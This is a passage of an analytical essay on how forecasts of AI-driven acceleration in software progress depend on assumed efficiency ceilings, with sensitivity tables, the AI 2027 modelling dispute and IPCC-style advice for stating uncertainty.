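Lists of possible improvements to AI have the opposite bias. Every entry is a factor of at least 1, so each new idea raises the total. An eighth gain of 3–10 would add 0.7 OOMs on average. Davidson and Houlden's list has no separate entry for the disadvantages of existing chips compared with the brain. If these reduced the total by a factor of between 1 and 10, the average would fall by half an OOM.

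## Test how much the bound changes the forecast

Before spending weeks on better guesses about the ceiling, a modeller should check whether the forecast depends on it. In Davidson and Houlden's four-line model, some results hardly change when the ceiling moves by 10 orders of magnitude, while others change as much as the ceiling does. The difference is mainly due to r, the returns to software R&D.

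### When a distant ceiling produces more speed

Let D be the number of times software can double between ASARA and the ceiling, x the number of doublings so far, and r₀ the starting value of r. The model's straight-line decline in r is then

r = r₀(1 − x/D)

Progress accelerates until r falls to 1, which happens after D(1 − 1/r₀) doublings. That point is 72% of the way to the ceiling if r₀ is 3.6, but about 17% of the way if r₀ is 1.2.

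Each doubling of software doubles the pace of progress p(1 − 1/r) times. Adding up these amounts until r reaches 1 gives the base-2 logarithm of the total speed-up. The 1 in the bracket contributes D(1 − 1/r₀). The 1/r contributes (D/r₀) ln r₀, because the integral of 1/(1 − x/D) is a logarithm. Together they give

log₂(peak pace ÷ initial pace) = pD(1 − 1/r₀ − (ln r₀)/r₀)

The right-hand side is proportional to D, so doubling the distance to the ceiling squares the speed-up. Squaring makes little difference to a speed-up of 1.12, but it turns 16 into 256. If r₀ is below 1, progress slows from the start, so the peak pace is the initial pace.

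To use the formula, a modeller has to convert OOMs into doublings. Counting one doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of software gives 3.3 doublings per OOM, and the paper's footnote uses 4, but neither fits the published results. Davidson and Houlden equate a year of AI progress with two years of software progress, or 8 doublings, so ten years of AI progress takes 80 doublings. Even at 4 doublings per OOM, the most distant ceiling in their range, 16 OOMs, would be only 64 doublings away. No run could then make ten years of progress, but 18% of their runs do so within one year.

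The 4 in the footnote refers to doublings of effective compute. The paper holds that software measured in copies doubles twice as fast as training efficiency, so the simulation probably uses 8 doublings per OOM. The table shows the peak pace as a multiple of the initial pace, with p set to 0.3.

| Doublings per OOM | r₀ = 1.2, 11 OOMs | r₀ = 3.6, 11 OOMs | r₀ = 3.6, 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.12 | 16 | 57 |
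| 4 | 1.14 | 29 | 131 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 816 | 17,000 |

At the median r₀, progress never gets much faster than it was on the first day, whichever conversion the modeller picks. At the top of the r₀ range, the choice of conversion affects the forecast more than the difference between 11 and 16 OOMs does.

### Progress in the first year

Most readers care less about peak pace than about how much progress fits into a year, which Davidson and Houlden report. The next table shows, to the nearest year, how many years of AI progress the model produces in the first year after ASARA. It uses 8 doublings per OOM and the median values for p and the initial speed-up (eightfold).

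| r₀ | Ceiling at 4 OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3.6 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 22 |

If the pace stayed constant, an eightfold speed-up of software would give four years of AI progress in a year. With an r₀ of 0.4, progress slows so quickly that software never gets near any of these ceilings. With an r₀ of 3.6, software almost reaches the ceiling within the year wherever it is set, so the modeller's choice of ceiling determines the forecast. In the middle row, raising the ceiling from 6 to 22 OOMs doubles the forecast.

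The 4-OOM column is the most useful for the dispute over "3–30 times". Four OOMs is the midpoint of the estimated gap between ASARA and human learning, so this column shows the forecast if software can never be more efficient than the brain. At the median r₀, the first year still brings nearly three years of progress.

This explains why the paper's first headline result is so stable. Three years of progress is 24 doublings, which fit into a year at a constant pace if ASARA speeds up software progress at least sixfold. The initial speed-up is above six in 60% of draws from the range of 2 to 32, and 57% of the paper's runs compress three years or more of progress into one. A modeller who wants to improve the 57% estimate should work on the initial speed-up, because doubling it makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast in this model.

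Davidson tested the ceiling himself after Finnveden questioned the cap on room above the brain. He used the paper's online tool to raise the cap from 10 OOMs to 16, which allows ceilings up to 22 OOMs beyond ASARA. That was two more than the corrected sum of his own upper ends, in case some of those were too low. The results were:

- The chance of more than three years of progress in one year, or in four months, barely moved.
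- The chance of more than ten years of progress in either period rose by about 10 percentage points, from around 15%.
- The chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

The last change follows almost directly from the new range. Under the original range, only a tenth of runs had a ceiling more than 15 OOMs away, and these would have had to come close to it within four months. Under the wider range, 44% of runs do. Davidson thought that 16 OOMs above the brain was too high but a reasonable choice, and that readers could reasonably raise the paper's figures accordingly.

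The bound also affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Davidson and Houlden write that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster than today, and potentially more than 10 times faster, but won't be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. Thirty years of progress would take 30 OOMs, and their range stops at 16, so the simulation could not have produced a 30-fold speed-up.

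The conclusion could still be right. If a modeller removes the cap of 10 OOMs and gives "fundamental improvements" the open range described earlier, in which each further tenfold gain has an even chance of existing, the probability of a ceiling more than 30 OOMs beyond ASARA is about 1 in 100,000. With two-to-one odds in favour of each further gain, it is about 1 in 1,000. A modeller can defend "very unlikely" on these grounds, but the defence depends on judgements about learning algorithms, not on the simulation.

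### The ceiling also changes r

So far r₀ and the ceiling have varied separately, as they do in the paper's simulation. But Davidson and Houlden got their median r₀ by lowering an r of 1.7 to allow for 3 OOMs of progress before ASARA, and the size of that cut depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is d OOMs beyond ASARA,

r₀ = 1.7 × d/(d + 3)

The published median r₀ of 1.2 doesn't satisfy this formula. The midpoint of the ceiling's range is 11 OOMs beyond ASARA, which gives an r₀ of 1.34. An r₀ of 1.2 requires a ceiling only 7 OOMs beyond ASARA, near the bottom of the range. The table shows how first-year progress changes if r₀ follows the formula.

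| Ceiling, OOMs beyond ASARA | r₀ from the formula | Years of progress, r₀ fixed at 1.2 | Years of progress, r₀ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.13 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 1.34 | 4 | 6 |
| 16 | 1.43 | 5 | 9 |
| 22 | 1.50 | 6 | 13 |

Raising the ceiling from 6 to 22 OOMs more than quadruples first-year progress when the two inputs are linked, but only doubles it when they are sampled independently. Independent sampling therefore makes the forecast look less sensitive to the ceiling than the paper's own reasoning implies.

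Even the chance that progress accelerates at all then depends on the ceiling. If r₀ is uncertain by a factor of three either way, as in the paper, progress accelerates (r₀ > 1) in 56% of draws with a ceiling at 6 OOMs and in 66% with a ceiling at 16. The published figure of about 60% happens to lie between these, so the link introduces little error into it.

The paper's variant that begins with present-day AI gives an idea of the bound's effect on the full simulation. In this variant, the boost from AI grows over five years, the median r is the unadjusted 1.7, and the ceiling is 9 to 19 OOMs away. The share of runs with at least ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, while the share with at least three years of progress rises only from 56% to 59%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the higher r and the more distant ceiling, though the gradual start may also contribute.

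To include the link, a modeller can sample today's r and the ceiling first, then calculate r₀ from them, which takes one extra line of code. This still treats the 3 OOMs before ASARA as certain and assumes that r falls linearly.

### What if r doesn't fall in a straight line?

Davidson and Houlden describe two alternatives. Returns might worsen while software is still far from its limit, for instance because many of the remaining improvements need enormous experiments that nobody can run. Or returns might stay near their current value until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit.

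In the second possibility, r₀ is 1.2 and the ceiling is at 11 OOMs. If r stays at 1.2 for the first 10 OOMs, the pace rises 16-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the straight line, and ten years of software progress takes about ten months. With a ceiling at 16 OOMs, 15 years of progress takes about 11 months. The ceiling here determines the forecast even at the median r₀.

For the first possibility, suppose r falls from 1.2 to 0.6 over the first 2 OOMs and stays there. The first year then produces roughly three years of progress whether the ceiling is 6 OOMs or 60.

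Ord suggests a different way to represent a ceiling, borrowed from models of population growth. If A is the level of AI and K the ceiling, ordinary exponential growth becomes

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The second term is tiny at first. When A is a thousandth of K, growth is 0.1% slower than it would be without a ceiling, and when A is a tenth of K, it is 10% slower. Nearly all the slowdown comes in the last order of magnitude before K. Ord proposes the same kind of correction for growth faster than exponential, where it would behave much like the late decline in r. He adds that a system's own size and complexity could make it level off well before it is close to perfect, so the K in this equation may not be the effective limit.

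A modeller can cover all these cases with one more parameter:

r = r₀(1 − (x/D)^k)

Setting k to 1 gives the straight line. With an r₀ of 1.2, progress accelerates for only the first 3% of the way to the ceiling if k is ½, the first 17% if k is 1, and the first 64% if k is 4. The choice of k also affects r₀. If k is 2, the first 3 of 10 OOMs lower r from 1.7 only to about 1.55.

There is no evidence for any particular value of k. The straight line is a reasonable middle choice. Varying k between ½ and 4 tests a model better than moving the ceiling by a few orders of magnitude.

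### Finding the input that matters most

Changing one input at a time becomes unwieldy when a model has many inputs. Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures how much of the uncertainty in a result would disappear if we knew one input exactly. Tadepalli applies it to his model of a software intelligence explosion.

In his model, an explosion requires two conditions. AI efficiency must improve fast enough, because with fixed hardware only better efficiency can increase the supply of AI research labour. AI must also take over new kinds of research task fast enough, because otherwise the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. Without efficiency gains, automation only spreads the same computation over more tasks.

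Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio that must exceed 1:

- The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. He puts these at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio is 1.07.
- The capability ratio compares how fast the share of human-only work shrinks with how fast it has to shrink. He estimates it at 3.45.

Tadepalli bases the capability ratio on time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses data on how research work divides into short and long tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46%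 of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more computation.

He then draws six inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. He stresses that 49% is a share of draws from ranges he chose, not the probability of an explosion.

To find the most important input, he gives each draw a score of 1 if it produces an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. When a share P of the draws score 1, the variance of the scores is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 here, about as high as it can be. Now suppose someone learns the rate of efficiency progress. If it is in the slowest fifth of its range, no draw explodes, so no uncertainty remains. If it is in the fastest fifth, 85% explode and the variance is about 0.13. The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, averages the remaining variance over all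 values of the input:

index = 1 − (average remaining variance ÷ original variance)

| Input | Share of the uncertainty it would remove |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research labour | 11% |
| How research work divides into short and long tasks | 2% |
| How easily one research task can replace another | 2% |
| Software's share of growth in time horizons | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | 0% |

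Learning all the inputs except efficiency would remove 24% of the uncertainty in the forecast. Removing the remaining 31% requires knowing both efficiency and the other inputs, because the same growth in research labour can allow an explosion at one rate of efficiency progress but not at another.

An index reflects the range the modeller gave an input, so a range that is too narrow makes the input look less important than it is. This weakness matters for ceilings, and Tadepalli's distribution for efficiency progress shows how it can arise. He combines four estimates, one of which is just 0.09 a year and counts only gains that don't depend on scale. He gives that estimate a sixth of the weight, but the combined distribution has a median of 0.92 and puts the probability of a rate of 0.09 or less at a few in a billion. A distribution that allowed for that estimate would probably put the share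 for efficiency above 45%.

His result also contains no information about ceilings. He defines an explosion as growth that keeps accelerating as technology improves without end, so any ceiling would make the share of explosions zero. The 49% therefore concerns whether recent trends are strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and it would be the same with 3 OOMs of room as with 30.

An index also depends on which result is being measured. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, whether progress accelerates at the start depends only on r₀, so r₀ has an index of 100% and the ceiling has an index of zero. For the level at which software stops improving, the ceiling has an index of 100%. A modeller who reports only one set of indices should say which result the indices are for.

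### Delays between generations

With an r₀ of 3.6, a ceiling at 16 OOMs, and 8 doublings per OOM, the pace of software progress rises 17,000-fold. Software doubles every 11 days when ASARA arrives, so at the peak it would double in less than a minute. Something other than the ceiling would surely limit the pace before then.

One candidate is Ord's generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In the loops he lists, it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, months to develop a better way to train a model, and seconds to develop a better scaffold (the program that runs a finished model as an agent). The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones keep going.

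If the generation time has a minimum and each generation improves AI by a constant factor, Ord expects growth during an explosion to speed up at first, as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would continue at a constant, very fast exponential rate until the ceiling slows it at the end.

Suppose each new generation of software takes at least a month and brings at most one OOM of improvement. Software can then gain no more than 12 OOMs in a year, so a ceiling of 13 OOMs gives the same one-year forecast as a ceiling of 30. The modeller still has to justify the limit of one OOM per generation, because a minimum time between generations doesn't limit how much each one improves.

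The retraining variant in Davidson and Houlden's paper doesn't test this, because training runs in it can shrink without limit. It assumes that whenever the pace of progress doubles, developers use up one doubling of software to halve the length of a training run. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five doublings of software, it now doubles after every six, which hardly changes the results. But after a thousandfold rise in pace, a three-month run would have to finish in about two hours.

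In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a model in which improvements affect research only after a fixed delay. Even when r is above 1, the level of AI never becomes infinite in finite time, however short the delay. In the long run, the total number of OOMs gained grows by a factor of roughly r during each delay. They set r to about 1.39, based on the central estimates of Chan and colleagues. Once growth has settled into that pattern, going from 11 to 16 OOMs takes only about 1.1 delays, or less than four months if each delay lasts three months. Moving the ceiling within that range would then greatly change the final level of AI but hardly change when it is reached.

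### Running out of experiments

The other candidate is compute for experiments. A thousand times more AI researchers would have to share the same chips, and many ideas are hard to judge without a test. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson and Houlden fix it at exactly 1 and call this an important assumption.

If σ is below 1, adding labour alone can raise research effort only up to a maximum. If σ is 1 or above, there is no maximum. When labour and compute contribute equally at the start, unlimited labour could at most double research effort if σ is 0.5, but could raise it about 500-fold if σ is 0.9.

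In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more computation per researcher. They did, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which would mean AI labour can largely make up for scarce chips.

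Their second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw computation. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the company's latest model, and these models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive even though chips have become cheaper. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

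The two versions have opposite implications. With σ above 1, an explosion requires that AI labour grow faster than ideas get harder to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. With σ below 1, it requires that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

Both estimates are fragile. They rest on 27 annual observations of four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is less robust than they suggest when they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. When they calculate the price of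 computation differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

If the second version is closer to the truth, software would improve more and more slowly after ASARA and might take decades to reach even a nearby ceiling. If the first is right, the straight-line model may understate the acceleration, and the ceiling matters more. The evidence doesn't yet favour either version, and we can't use Tadepalli's 49% to choose between them because his model leaves out computation for experiments.

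### Which questions need a bound

A forecast that progress will reach *at least* some level requires only that the ceiling be high enough to allow it. A few OOMs are enough for three years of progress in one year, and the comparison with human learning makes that much room plausible without any guesses about what lies beyond the brain. Ten years of progress in one year requires more than 10 OOMs. If the brain is 4 OOMs ahead of ASARA, the forecaster has to argue that more than 6 OOMs are possible beyond the brain, but doesn't have to estimate the maximum.

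An upper bound is necessary for claims that progress will reach *at most* some level, such as that it won't be 30 times faster. It is also necessary for averages, which a few very distant ceilings can dominate, and for estimates of how capable AI will be when the explosion ends. For these results, a reader should ask why the bound uses a factor of 30 and not 300.

For a claim about a single year, a minimum generation time or a shortage of experiments may be a better bound than one on the software itself, because it may give a lower maximum than any theory of learning. Companies can also measure how long their training runs take and how much progress slows when researchers have fewer chips.

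## State the uncertainty with the results

Readers can tell which results depend on the ceiling only if the modeller reports how each result changes with it. Recent models all lack the same number, but the papers presenting them report this in very different ways.

### How published models report the missing limit

Davidson and Houlden put a range for the limit into their simulation and round the main results to about 60% and 20%. Rounding is sensible because the unrounded figures are 57% and 18% in the main text but 56% and 17% in an appendix. But "about 20%" suggests an answer between 15% and 25%, and when Davidson raised the upper end of the range by 6 OOMs, that result rose to almost 30%. The paper describes the limit as a "massive remaining uncertainty", a caveat Davidson added after the LessWrong exchange. It also plots sample runs with limits of 7, 10.5 and 14 OOMs, but all three lie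 inside the published range, so the plot doesn't show what happens if the range is wrong.

Chan and colleagues don't estimate the limit. Their tenfold acceleration is conditional on r staying at its estimated level, and they mention only in an endnote that r will eventually fall. Their presentation is accurate, but readers can easily repeat the tenfold figure without its condition.

Tadepalli, whose model has no ceiling, trusts his headline figure of 49% less than his finding that efficiency constrains an explosion more tightly than capability in 80% of draws. That finding depends only on which of two ratios is lower, not on whether either is above 1. A modeller with poor data can often find a comparison like this that is more reliable than the headline percentage.

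In the last stage of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), progress levels off at "the limits of intelligence", but the post announcing the model gives no figure for them. The modellers ignore these limits in one simplified calculation because they usually slow the approach to superintelligence only somewhat. That is reasonable because they are forecasting when AI will reach superintelligence, which they define as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional. The limits only have to be above that level for this forecast, but a forecast of where AI stops improving would need a figure for them.

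Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, reports the model's output next to his own estimates. With his inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year, which he raises to 30%. He raises the chance of this happening within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Readers can therefore see how much of each forecast comes from the simulation and how much from his adjustments.

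### The dispute over AI 2027

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of an earlier model from the same group, the forecast behind *AI 2027*. He made a harsher version of the complaint about "3–30 times". The earlier model estimated when AI could replace an AI company's best programmers, not the limit on software, but it also relied on numbers that nobody had measured.

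The forecasters gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of METR's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then from any starting value. When someone cut the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman programmer was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The simulation fixed the 10% instead of varying it, even though the result depended heavily on it.

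Another of titotal's objections was to the assumed ceiling on AI scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their figure for the best human. The data didn't show where the curve would level off, so they assumed 2.0. They also tried 1.75 and 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference. But all three values are above 1.5, and if the curve levels off at 1.4, AI never matches the best human. The forecasters replied that they had good reason to expect scores well above 1, and a ceiling just below the best human would indeed be a strange coincidence. Still, their test couldn't show that the ceiling was unimportant, because they tried no value low enough to change the answer. They also didn't use the fitted curve in the simulation, where they entered their own dates instead.

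titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit the time-horizon data, with arrival dates from less than a year away to never. A graph that the forecasters had shared widely turned out not to come from their model at all, and they agreed that it was unrepresentative.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms but acknowledges several errors. One bug that titotal found had made the median date nine months too early. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic had pointed out, along with some smaller problems, moved the median in Lifland's version of the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman programmer by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. None of the ranges in the original simulation allowed for mistakes in the simulation itself, and Lifland now makes a separate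 allowance for them. He moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly because of possible mistakes in the newer model and shortages of training data.

### For and against publishing rough numbers

The forecasters' main defence was that people have to act on some view of the future anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is acting on a guess about how soon AI will change the profession, even if they refuse to estimate a date. The AI Futures Project argues that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and that publishing the model lets other people find its flaws. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, gives the example of an OpenAI forecaster's estimate of the computation that transformative AI would need to run. Kokotajlo noticed that the estimate was 8 to 10 OOMs above the figure for GPT-4, and he could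 dispute it only because it had been published.

titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed in principle but replied that the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, or that one should give some weight to AI companies' own short forecasts, and the two lead to very different plans. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, doubts that AI policies robust to extreme uncertainty exist, or that they would be good policies if they did. The ceiling on software raises the same difficulty, since a very wide flat range amounts to a confident prediction that the ceiling is far away.

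The case against publishing is that readers treat a simulation as evidence. They also repeat the numbers more often than the caveats. For example, a reader who sees only the combined 18 OOMs for software and chips can't tell that much of the total came from interviews. Prominent warnings would help, but modellers have a reason to tone them down. Lifland admitted that he hesitated to add one to the *AI 2027* forecast because readers outside the field might then dismiss the forecast as useless.

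The arguments for publication mostly support releasing the model, its inputs and the reasons for them. They support putting a percentage in a headline much less, because nobody can correct it or rerun the calculation without the rest.

### Five ways to express the uncertainty

The chance of ten years of progress in one year depends strongly on the ceiling, so it is a good test of the options.

Davidson and Houlden use **one distribution** for the ceiling and get 18%. A reader can easily remember that figure and compare it with other risks. But it combines uncertainty about r, which experiments could reduce, with a guess about the ceiling, and the reader can't separate the two.

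**Several scenarios** can show the results for different ceilings separately. In one scenario, no software learns more efficiently than the brain, and the ceiling is 4 OOMs beyond ASARA. In two others, the ceiling is 11 and 22 OOMs beyond ASARA. With the other inputs at their medians and r linked to the ceiling, the three scenarios give about 2, 6 and 13 years of progress in the first year, respectively. Scenarios are easy to picture, but readers will attach their own probabilities to them. When the UN's climate panel published emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would have to guess how likely each one was. Many later studies treated a very high emissions scenario as "business as usual", although its designers had not presented it as the most likely outcome.

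**Results conditional on the ceiling** are more informative, because readers can look up the result for whichever ceiling they find plausible. Chan and colleagues, for example, assume that r stays at about 1.39, so their tenfold acceleration takes less than 3 OOMs of software improvement. The table gives the peak pace, as a multiple of the initial pace, for their inputs under two assumptions about r.

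| Ceiling, OOMs away | r constant up to the ceiling | r falls in a straight line to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 220 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 19,000 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 1.7 million | 9.2 |

If r falls in a straight line, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, a tenfold acceleration requires a ceiling about 17 OOMs away. The result therefore depends heavily on r staying constant, which a reader can't tell from the sentence in the paper. Such tables quickly become unreadable, however, when a model has several unknowns of this kind.

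**An interval of probabilities** reports the lowest and highest answers that reasonable ceilings give. A ceiling below 10 OOMs makes ten years of progress impossible. Raising the upper end from 16 to 22 OOMs lifted the average from 18% to about 28%, so the added ceilings must give ten years of progress more than 40% of the time. The interval therefore runs from zero to over 40%. A range that wide doesn't hide the uncertainty, but it is hard to act on, and it still depends on a judgment that 22 OOMs is reasonable and 30 isn't.

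**Giving no number**, as Chan and colleagues do for the limit, avoids anchoring readers on a guess. But it also gives critics nothing to correct, and readers who need a number will take one from another paper.

Conditional results are the best default for the ceiling, because only one input is involved and a short table covers most of the disagreement. A modeller who also wants to give an overall percentage can put it below the table, labelled as a judgement.

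### What climate scientists do

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the chance of an outcome, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence ranges from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. A weather forecaster and a stranger might both put the chance of rain at 30%, but only the forecaster's estimate deserves high confidence.

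The IPCC's treatment of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is especially relevant because the upper end is harder to establish than the lower. Without feedbacks, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. If feedbacks such as extra water vapour account for a fraction f of the total warming, the total is 1.2/(1 − f), or 3°C when f is 0.6. Lowering f by 0.15 from there reduces the total by 0.8°C, while raising f by 0.15 increases it by 1.8°C, so a symmetrical error in f produces a long upper tail in the warming estimate.

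In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity and wrote that it could not exclude substantially higher values. By 2021 it had enough evidence for a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. It had high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end, because it still could not rule out values above 5°C. Davidson and Houlden could likewise have stated their confidence in each end of their 6–16 OOM range separately.

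The panel also reports poorly understood possibilities separately from its main ranges. For a scenario with very high emissions, its 2021 report gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. The panel adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres can't be ruled out, because scientists don't understand how fast ice sheets might collapse. A modeller could likewise show a ceiling of 22 OOMs as a separate line on the graph that doesn't affect the main percentage.

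The IPCC's 2010 guidance tells authors to be only as precise as their evidence allows. Depending on the evidence, they might only name the factors that govern a quantity, or they might give its direction, its order of magnitude, a range, a probability or a full distribution. For room for improvement above the brain, the evidence supports a direction (some improvement is probably possible) but arguably not an order of magnitude, so a full distribution is several steps more precise than the evidence allows.

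The IPCC's words can mislead too. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people read terms such as "very likely" as much closer to 50% than the panel intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem. The comparison with climate is also limited because climate scientists can check their estimates against thermometer records, ancient climates and the physics of clouds, while nobody has comparable independent checks on the limits of learning.

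### Grade the inputs

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed in 1990 that every number used in policy should come with a "pedigree", a score for how people obtained it. One common version scores the empirical basis from 4 (a large sample of direct measurements) through 3 (a small sample), 2 (derived or modelled data) and 1 (an educated guess) to 0 (crude speculation). Davidson and Houlden's inputs might score as follows, though another grader could easily differ by a point:

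| Input | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to software R&D (r) | 2 | Data on computer vision, followed by five adjustments |
| Gap between ASARA and human learning | 1–2 | A derived figure for the brain and an assumed training run |
| Initial speed-up | 1 | Opinions of a few researchers and a formula |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 1 | Assumption |
| Room above the brain | 0–1 | Seven guesses, one with a calculation based on text models |

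Each forecast can then be given the lowest score among the inputs that materially affect it. The forecast of three years of progress in one year would get a 1 because it depends mainly on the initial speed-up. The claim that progress won't be 30 times faster would get a 0 or a 1 because it depends on room above the brain.

### A statement for the distance to limits

Davidson and Houlden's paper contains most of what a reader needs to judge the ceiling, but the information is spread across a summary, a section on inputs, several appendices and an online discussion. The following statement combines it for their published range.

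| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Definition | How many factors of ten more training compute the first ASARA would need, with its methods unchanged, to match the best AI researcher that any software could produce from 10^28 FLOP on the same chips and at the same running cost |
| Range | 6 to 16 OOMs, midpoint 11 |
| Support for the lower end | 2 OOMs from a comparison with the brain and 4 from judgement. If the brain is close to the best possible learner, the true value is below 6. |
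| Support for the upper end | 6 OOMs from the same comparison and 10 from judgement. The guesses behind the 10 multiply to 14. No theorem, physical law or trend excludes a higher value. |
| Distribution | Every OOM in the range is equally likely, and values outside it have zero probability. Convenience is the only reason for this shape. |
| Confidence | Low for the lower end, very low for the upper end |
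| Left out | An early stall of current methods, a radically new kind of AI, better hardware, and the effect of the ceiling on the starting value of r |
| If the upper end is 10 times higher | The chance of three years of progress in one year stays near 57%. The chance of ten years rises from 18% to about 20%. |
| If it is a million times higher | The chance of three years still hardly moves. The chance of ten years rises to about 28%, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months goes from about zero to 10%. |
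| What would change the range | If ASARA needs only 10^27 FLOP, both ends fall by one OOM. An AI that matched human researchers after less than 10^24 FLOP of training would show that the estimated efficiency of human learning isn't the limit. |

The figures for an upper end a million times higher come from Davidson's rerun, and the 20% is an interpolation between his two runs. The paper's summary needs only one sentence about this: "The chance of ten years of progress in one year is about 20% if software can improve by at most 16 OOMs, which is a guess, and nearly 30% if the maximum is 22 OOMs."

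### A checklist for judging someone else's model

A reader can look for most of the faults below without running any code.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The parameter has no clear meaning | The paper gives a number of OOMs but no starting system, or doesn't say whether ability or computation stays fixed |
| A guess looks like a finding | The source cited for an endpoint turns out to be an opinion, or another paper that cites the same opinion |
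| The bound belongs to something else | A law about energy appears in support of a limit on learning |
| Someone adjusted the total by hand | The components multiply to one figure and the simulation uses another |
| The bound produces the conclusion | The model "rules out" an outcome that lies beyond the end of an input range |
| The sensitivity test is too narrow | Every value tested lies on the same side of the threshold that matters |
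| Linked inputs vary separately | The text calculates one input from another, but the simulation draws both independently |
| A condition has gone missing | The body of the paper has an "if" that the abstract or the press coverage lacks |
| The graph isn't the model's | Nobody can reproduce the published curve from the published inputs |
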